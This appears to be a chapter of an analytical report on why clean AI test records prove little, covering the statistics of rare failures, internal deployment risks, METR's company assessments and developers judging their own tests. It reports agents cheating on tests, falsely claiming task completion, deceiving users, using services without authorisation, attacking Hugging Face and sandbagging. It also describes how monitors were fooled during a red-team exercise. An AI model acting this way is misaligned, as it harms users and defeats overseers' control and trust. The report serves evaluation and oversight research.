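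Reading the chain of thought is simpler, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident without it. They also warn that they had no way to verify what the models wrote. A transcript can leave out a lot, as Mythos 5's 2% and 45% show. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so a monitor searching for such reasoning would have found none in the rest. Anthropic found that reasoning that presents an attack as harmless can also mislead a monitor. In December 2026 AISI reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves testers with less to read.

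## How much a clean test record can prove

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in use, testers may miss a dangerous fault because it appears too rarely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Simple statistics can put an upper limit on what a clean record from such a small sample proves.

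### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on any given run with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

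*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is good once *n* exceeds about 30. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users give the model 100 million tasks a day, the true number of failures could be anywhere from zero to 30,000 a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million, or about one failure a day at that volume, takes about 300 million clean runs.

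Public safety tests are far smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 items. A clean result on that test puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 701, compared with one in 174 for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that misbehaved once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

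Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a model fails once in 100 prompts, 299 independent prompts reduce the chance of seeing no failures to 5%. A clean result on AdvBench also shifts the odds between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5% by a factor of nearly 14 towards the lower rate. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A clean record on a test of ordinary size is therefore good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. That may be enough for rude replies, but not for help with a biological weapon, where one failure could be a disaster.

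### Ten runs of Mythos 5

Very small samples can miss even common failures. In AISI's July test, nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs contained unsanctioned actions, a rate of 21%. At that rate, the chance that ten runs would show nothing is

(1 − 9/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about one in ten. A tester would need 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. METR's usual six runs per task would miss a failure this common about one time in four.

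The 21% figure is uncertain. Even if the 43 runs had been independent, which they were not, they would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 36%. At a true rate of 10%, a set of ten runs would be entirely clean about one time in three.

### The 1993 results on critical software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long testing would take. If a flight-control system may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

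Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the testing. One is to extrapolate from the decline in the failure rate as programmers fix each bug they find. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. From that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

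Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But testing cannot establish that failures are that independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually did so once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicted. It is similarly difficult to show by testing that the layers of safeguards around an AI model fail independently.

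Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion, they calculated that after *t*₀ clean hours, the probability of a further *t* clean hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. For example, after 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

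Other authors have cited an earlier paper by Littlewood and Strigini as setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the pair deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up and the method for checking each output can be trusted.

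A developer can copy a model far more easily than an aircraft. If an agent's task takes an hour, 300 million runs would keep 34,000 copies busy for a year, and OpenAI already ran tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But a model may be replaced before a year of testing ends. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months. No team of people could read 300 million transcripts, so another model would have to grade them. If that grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, even a long clean record is no evidence that the failure is absent.

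### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three counts every run as a fresh piece of evidence. Test prompts often come in families, written from the same template, and a model that handles one member of a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate when applied to a clean record.

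Agents that communicate can form much larger groups. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents in ten groups of 1,000, and each group shares a message board like the one OpenAI's agents made. With the same *ρ* of 0.1, those runs provide about as much evidence as 99 independent runs, so the limit after a clean record is about 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. If all the agents in a group do the same thing, the developer has in effect run only ten trials, and the limit is 26 in 100.

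Agents can affect one another even when they run at different times. In AISI's test, later agents used what an earlier one had left online, so the agents did not all start from the same position.

A developer can make test runs independent again by isolating each one from the others, but the record then covers only agents working alone. If users connect the agents, that clean record can't establish any limit on what they will do as a group. OpenAI's agents were working as a group when they attacked Hugging Face.

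Reusing earlier work also makes long tasks easier to complete. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of testing for dangerous tasks that agents almost never finish. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and record whether it gets past. The researchers asked how many attempts in real use a clean record can cover, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

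How much a clean test record can prove depends on whether a failure erases the agent's earlier progress. Suppose an agent must pass *k* milestones, has a small chance *p* of passing each one, and gets *B* attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!, which is much larger. With four milestones, a one-in-1,000 chance at each and 100 attempts, the agent finishes about one time in ten billion if failures send it back to the beginning and about one time in 250,000 if it keeps its progress.

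Suppose that testers run each of the four milestones ten times and never see a success. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. Under Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formula, this record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

Even these figures depend on the assumption that an agent in use never has a better chance at a milestone than it had in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. An agent could easily have a better chance if it inherits a working password or a note about which approaches have failed.

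### Unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks

The rule of three also requires testers to draw their cases from the situations in which the model will be used. Otherwise, it gives no limit on failures in use, because the model could fail constantly in situations the test left out. The same problem arises if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

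Attackers create a further difficulty because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users will hardly ever type it, and a test of any realistic size will miss it. But someone who wants the forbidden answer will search for that prompt, and once they find it, they can use it repeatedly and perhaps publish it. The failure rate for that person is then close to 100%. To assess the risk of misuse, developers need to know how hard it is for an attacker to find such a prompt, and a failure rate averaged over random prompts does not measure that.

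### Forecasting from near misses

A clean record doesn't show that some safe answers came much closer to failure than others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use that difference to forecast rare behaviour. A language model's replies vary between attempts, so a prompt that it refuses once may produce the bad behaviour on the thousandth try. They call the chance of this happening on any one attempt the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.

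They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest probability should grow with the number of prompts. If *q* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, then −log(−log *q*) should rise roughly linearly with log *n*, so each tenfold increase in prompts should divide −log *q* by about the same number. The table shows an invented case in which that number is two.

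| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly get a clean record. But the forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, one will work one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated it 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often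 models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far better than a record of zeros. The method assumes that testers already know which behaviour to look for, that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in deployment, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is a factor of a million. The method is also expensive for agents, because estimating a small probability takes many runs from the same starting point, and each run can last hours.

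### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling. Experts try different attacks, use software to optimise their prompts, or train the model to bring out the behaviour they are looking for. One reproducible failure proves that the model can behave that way, a possibility that no clean record can rule out.

A search that finds nothing is harder to weigh. If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. That trial can still be strong evidence. If a search finds a flaw in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items, with no failures, to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000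 rather than one in 1,000.

The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and real testers seldom know their own. To measure the higher figure, they must run the search on models they know have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their searches do on them. Even a measured figure won't carry over to the model being tested if its flaw is better hidden than those in the practice models.

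Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can mislead, either by missing a failure because it looked in the wrong place or by finding one so unusual that no user would ever encounter it. A search may also not show how often a failure occurs. For example, AISI's replays of the July incident started just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, so they do not show how often the model reaches that point unaided.

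### Adding what is already known

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to an observer with no prior opinion, and engineers usually have one. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine it with the test results. In the simplest version of their formula, the prior opinion counts as *b* extra hours of clean running:

(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

An engineer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure must start with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. Nearly all the confidence comes from that prior, so the engineer needs a good reason for it.

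A developer's past success is a weak reason to believe that its next model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all of the last *n* products met the standard, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer with ten safe models in a row, that is 11/12, or about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate holds only if the eleventh model is similar to the others, and developers release new models because the new ones can do more.

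Aircraft makers have a better reason, because they understand how their critical systems work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident, from design and analysis, that a system contains no dangerous fault, then *n* clean hours of testing justify expecting about 10*n* more. Makers can also build up the record in stages. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and a clean first year would then support more flying in the second.

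Releasing an AI model to a few users and then to more follows the same pattern, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI systems may not qualify for the tenfold gain, because nobody understands them well enough to be 95% confident in them before testing begins. Without that gain, a developer that wants even odds of avoiding a failure can make each stage only about as long as all the failure-free use so far. The record also accumulates only while the system stays the same, so a developer that replaces its model every few months has to start a new record each time, unless it can show that the old one still applies.

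## From the tested model to the system in use

A test before release can prevent only harm that would come after release. It also covers one version of a model in one set-up, and users may end up with a different version or set-up.

### Risks before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay, describes three ways a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it without the company's safeguards. Employees could misuse it. The model could also, as early as training, pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

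A company can withdraw a model from customers or forbid its staff to use it, but the weights still exist and somebody can steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their precautions could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before staff began using a model widely. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, since it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

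Companies differ in how well they guard their models' weights against theft. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to them, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that also covers AI risk. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and the charity knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

Three months after METR's essay, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a system used only inside the company that developed it may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than a public product, and may help build the company's next models. They worried most about two outcomes. A scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could gather resources while automating the company's research. Or the automation could work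 as intended and give one company so much power, unnoticed from outside, that it disrupted democratic institutions.

They also argued that companies have a growing incentive to keep their best systems to themselves. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the company with the best system extends its lead by using it, while selling it helps competitors. Some systems might then only ever be used internally, so a testing requirement tied to public release would never apply to them.

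In April 2025 much of this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that people outside the companies knew little about internal use. The Hugging Face attack has since provided an example. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

Problems can also arise well before a launch. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Internal versions of models already on sale can also have fewer safety filters than the public versions. Outsiders see little of this internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes specific information that companies should report to make it more visible.

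### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, was the first systematic outside study of these risks. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

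The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR researcher David Rein compiled 16 good and 16 bad plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart, according to 80,000 Hours. In another trial, Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of four runs.

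The evidence on motive came largely from cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions in METR's own tests that METR judged to be cheating. Some apparent successes on the longest tasks were cheats, so counting them would have overstated what the agents could do without cheating. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

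Setting up unauthorised agents goes far beyond cheating on a test, but a shortage of computing power can lead a model to do either. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given for this was out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found someone online offering a different model for free. An agent that behaved the same way inside an AI company might use the company's computers without permission.

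METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

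| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Reports from participating companies, shared anonymously | 2 |

These numbers don't measure the rate of misconduct. METR picked the 18 cases from its own tests after a quick review because they were the most interesting, and it does not know how many runs produced the public cases. The large number of cases from Anthropic doesn't show that its models behave worse, since Anthropic may have published more. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

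The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and he disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But he could plan in private, and METR writes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes as they read a model's reasoning. He expected that a model taking many harmful actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

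METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" when it reported this finding, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The motive it had documented was a willingness to break rules to finish a task or appear to have finished it.

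METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The events at OpenAI that summer do not quite test this forecast, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but they show how much METR's reassurance depends on the company's response. OpenAI's agents faced no determined effort to stop them until 19 July.

METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Between August and October it did a narrower assessment, which covered only Anthropic and focused mainly on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

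Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's central estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but was very unsure of that figure.

This kind of speed-up happens before any release decision. It gives the company less time to find out what its models do and may bring more dangerous models sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

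### What changes after a test

Even if nothing goes wrong before launch, the system people use may differ from the one the developer tested. Stix and colleagues count a model's prompts and the databases it can consult as part of an AI system, along with its weights, because prompts and databases strongly influence what the model can do. A company can therefore sell a more capable system without changing the model's weights.

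Tools affect how well a model performs. METR's estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was more than twice as long with one scaffold as with another. An agent tested in a bare sandbox may also go on to work with an employee's full access. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who use agents at technology companies let them inherit the user's permissions and act without asking.

Instructions can change a model's behavior just as sharply. When AISI replayed the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked in every run without an explicit prohibition, but in only three runs in 25 with one. Many businesses that build products on a model write their own system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's request. If a developer's good test result depended on a sentence in its own prompt, the model could behave worse in a customer's product that leaves that sentence out.

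Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and in the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single demonstration could restore a hidden ability. A customer who fine-tunes a model on company data could in principle do the same by accident, if the data covered the relevant task.

Developers also replace models, and a newer version is not always better behaved. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, according to the system card figures that 80,000 Hours cites. The previous model did so in 7%, and the one before that in 10%. A customer who checked either older model and then accepted an automatic update would have underestimated the rate by a factor of three or four. Updates can also help, as with the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI supplied after SecureBio's first findings.

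New users bring new tasks, some much harder than those in the test. This may be why METR saw much more cheating than companies report in their system cards. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to difficulty, since cheating becomes very common only when the task is extremely hard or impossible. A developer that tests a model on moderate tasks could accurately report a low rate of cheating, even though customers who give it the hardest tasks would see a high one.

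The best measurement of many agents working together comes from the Hugging Face attack, in which more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board took part. Nobody has a matching figure for the same agents working alone, so the effect of working in a group remains unmeasured. A customer can create such a group by giving several agents a shared workspace.

A developer that releases a model's weights to the public loses nearly all control over how the model is set up and used. Anyone who downloads the weights can replace the instructions, connect new tools, leave out the external filters and train away refusals. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded. The relevant tests for such a model are therefore those run without safeguards, after testers have trained it as hard as a determined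 user would.

### When the product behaves better than the test

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than the product is. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, the models ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, production system prompts or automatic reviews of their actions. OpenAI has found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure (roughly, to break into the computer systems around them) can fall more than 100-fold when they run with its production software and instructions.

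A reduction of that size means that the rate of misconduct in a bare research environment is a poor estimate of the rate in a finished product. A critic who applied the research rate directly to the product could overstate the danger a hundredfold. The reduction also suggests that fairly ordinary measures, such as clearer instructions and software built for the job, can greatly reduce misconduct even if the underlying model stays the same.

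But the risk depends on the starting rate and the amount of use as well as the 100-fold fall. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in one of every 100 test runs, and the production set-up cuts this to one in 10,000. A developer that makes 10,000 test runs will see about 100 attacks. If users then give the product 100 million comparable tasks a day, it will make about 10,000 attacks a day. The true number should be much lower, because most real tasks offer far less reason to attack anything than a hacking test does, but the developer can't calculate it from the ratio alone.

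The fall may be smaller for some models or tasks. The instruction in AISI's replays reduced attacks by a factor of about eight, though that was a different measure in a much harder situation, in which the model was already on the point of attacking. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below one in 10,000 in a new setting would take about 30,000 clean runs.

It is also unclear how well the result applies outside OpenAI's own products. Customers who build agents through the programming interface often supply their own software and instructions. Inside the company, research models may run without the production set-up, as they did in July at the start of the worst incident so far. A developer that relies on the 100-fold reduction should therefore treat the production set-up as part of the tested system and test again when it changes. It also needs results from the model without that protection,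 to know what would happen if somebody removed it.

### Assessing a company repeatedly

If a model can become dangerous at any point in its life, and the danger depends on how the company uses it, an assessor could examine the company at regular intervals instead of each model at launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for periodic assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a picture of the industry. The Frontier Risk Report was the pilot for this plan.

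The approach has a clear advantage for internal risks. Testing a model can give evidence about its means and motives, but its opportunities depend on the company's permissions, monitoring and security. An assessor who looks at the whole company can examine all of these, along with models that will never go on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three questions for such an assessment:

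- What do the company's internal incidents reveal about its models, and could training be suppressing the evidence of something worse?
- Could its agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up its own development?

How often to do this is harder to settle. METR's pilot examined the four companies between 16 February and 16 March, and the report came out nine weeks later. Developers can replace a model in about that time, so such a report could be nearly out of date when it appears. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessment by independent evaluators who work inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and special investigations after serious incidents. They accept periodic reviews as a stopgap.

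More frequent reports would help assessors notice sooner when an earlier conclusion no longer holds, but they would not fix weak methods. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests that exist.

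These assessments take time from both the evaluator and the company. Bot Mutiny reports that the work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for more than eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's people. At that rate, continuous work on a single question at four companies would need about ten full-time evaluators, which seems affordable. METR alone raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although this has to pay for all its work. Finding enough people who can judge the evidence may be harder than funding them.

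The companies have other reasons to hesitate. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators on the premises will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Hosting them also takes staff away from other work. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take away. These measures would protect secrets, but each makes it harder for evaluators to notice problems that nobody thought to look for, which is one of the main reasons to have them on site.

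Some companies have decided that outside evaluation is worthwhile. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

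After release, the developer also has to watch the system in use. Monitoring can find failures too rare for any test to catch, and it covers the tools, users and combinations of agents that occur in practice. But it has to work on an enormous scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 100 million daily tasks would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to review, so another program would have to sort them. Monitoring also means looking at what customers do, and the developer can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers.

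A developer also cannot assume that its monitors will stay as good as they are. In the spring, METR found that monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It thought reading a model's reasoning was likely to work because the most advanced models still needed to write it out to do hard tasks. By December, AISI reported that the most advanced models increasingly did not need to do this.

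An assessment of the whole company can also check the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine whether staff review and escalate the alerts they receive. OpenAI's response failed at this step in June.

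## The developer as judge of its own tests

For most leading models, the company that built the model and wants to sell it also decides what these tests and monitors have found. Its staff can report every number truthfully and still reach too favourable a verdict, because they have a lot of discretion in interpreting the numbers.

### Where discretion enters

A developer's discretion starts with choosing which tests to run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. A team with a launch date will lean towards tests that already exist. Two sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover unintended communication between agents and whether the model leaves a planted temptation alone during hard ExploitGym tasks. Both test for behaviour that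 closely resembles the conduct behind the Hugging Face attack, which probably prompted them. Tests like these can be missing before an incident even if nobody suppresses them, because building a new test takes time and nothing has yet gone wrong without it.

Developers can change their own thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. There is a reasonable argument for it, since holding back a model prevents little harm if a less protected one is already on sale. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else, even if each company follows its own rules in good faith.

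OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). eWeek reports that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. There is little sign that OpenAI was relaxing the rules, although rewriting them as a product nears the limit looks bad. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, two days before the release. It had written the threshold, judged that the model met it, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

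When results are ambiguous, a developer can bias a test more subtly by looking for faults in it only when a model fails. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 80% of the time, and a safe one fails it 10% of the time because the test has faults. The safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to pass (90% against 20%). If staff excuse half of all failures, rightly or wrongly, the safe model passes 95% of the time and the dangerous one 60%, so the safe model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. Each excuse may have seemed reasonable to the person who made it. METR warned of the same bias when it corrected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon for faulty tasks.

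Anthropic first explained its agents' intrusions as mainly an operational failure, which was also the more convenient explanation for a company that sells the models. It later changed its mind, so a developer can correct an explanation that suits it, but outsiders had little way to correct this one.

A launch date can bias the release decision by shifting the burden of proof. Staff would otherwise have to show that the model is safe enough, but once customers are waiting and a rival is about to release, anyone who wants a delay has to justify it, often with evidence they could gather only if the launch were delayed.

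The developer then decides what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It also contained no code, while Hugging Face's slightly shorter report did.

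OpenAI also chose the outside investigators and limited the period they examined. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give that period as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the first weeks of the incident. Jackson and Ford accept that such limits could have legitimate reasons, including the size of the job, but object that the company under investigation set them.

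### The case for the developer

Developers have advantages as judges of their own tests. They have the model's weights, its earlier snapshots, a version without safeguards, and the records of its training and internal use. They also know what training rewarded, which can explain behavior that puzzles outsiders. AISI's researchers lacked that information when they tried to explain Mythos 5's reasoning.

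Developers can also act quickly. They can test a snapshot of the model during training and change course, whereas METR's study of four companies came out nine weeks after the period it examined.

Some test results would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model, such as an account of exactly where it succeeded in planning a biological weapon or which prompt defeats a filter, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside checks but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

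A company may also have to pay for the harm its product does, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a financial reason to test well. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. It is also weaker for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Most of this supports having developers run the tests, but it less clearly supports letting them make the final judgment on the results. An outsider could read those results under a confidentiality agreement, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

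### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal testing can stop a release is OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

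By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. This case counts against the view that developers always find a way to pass their own models.

Still, it is a single decision, and OpenAI made it under unusual scrutiny, ten weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company already had a new leading product.

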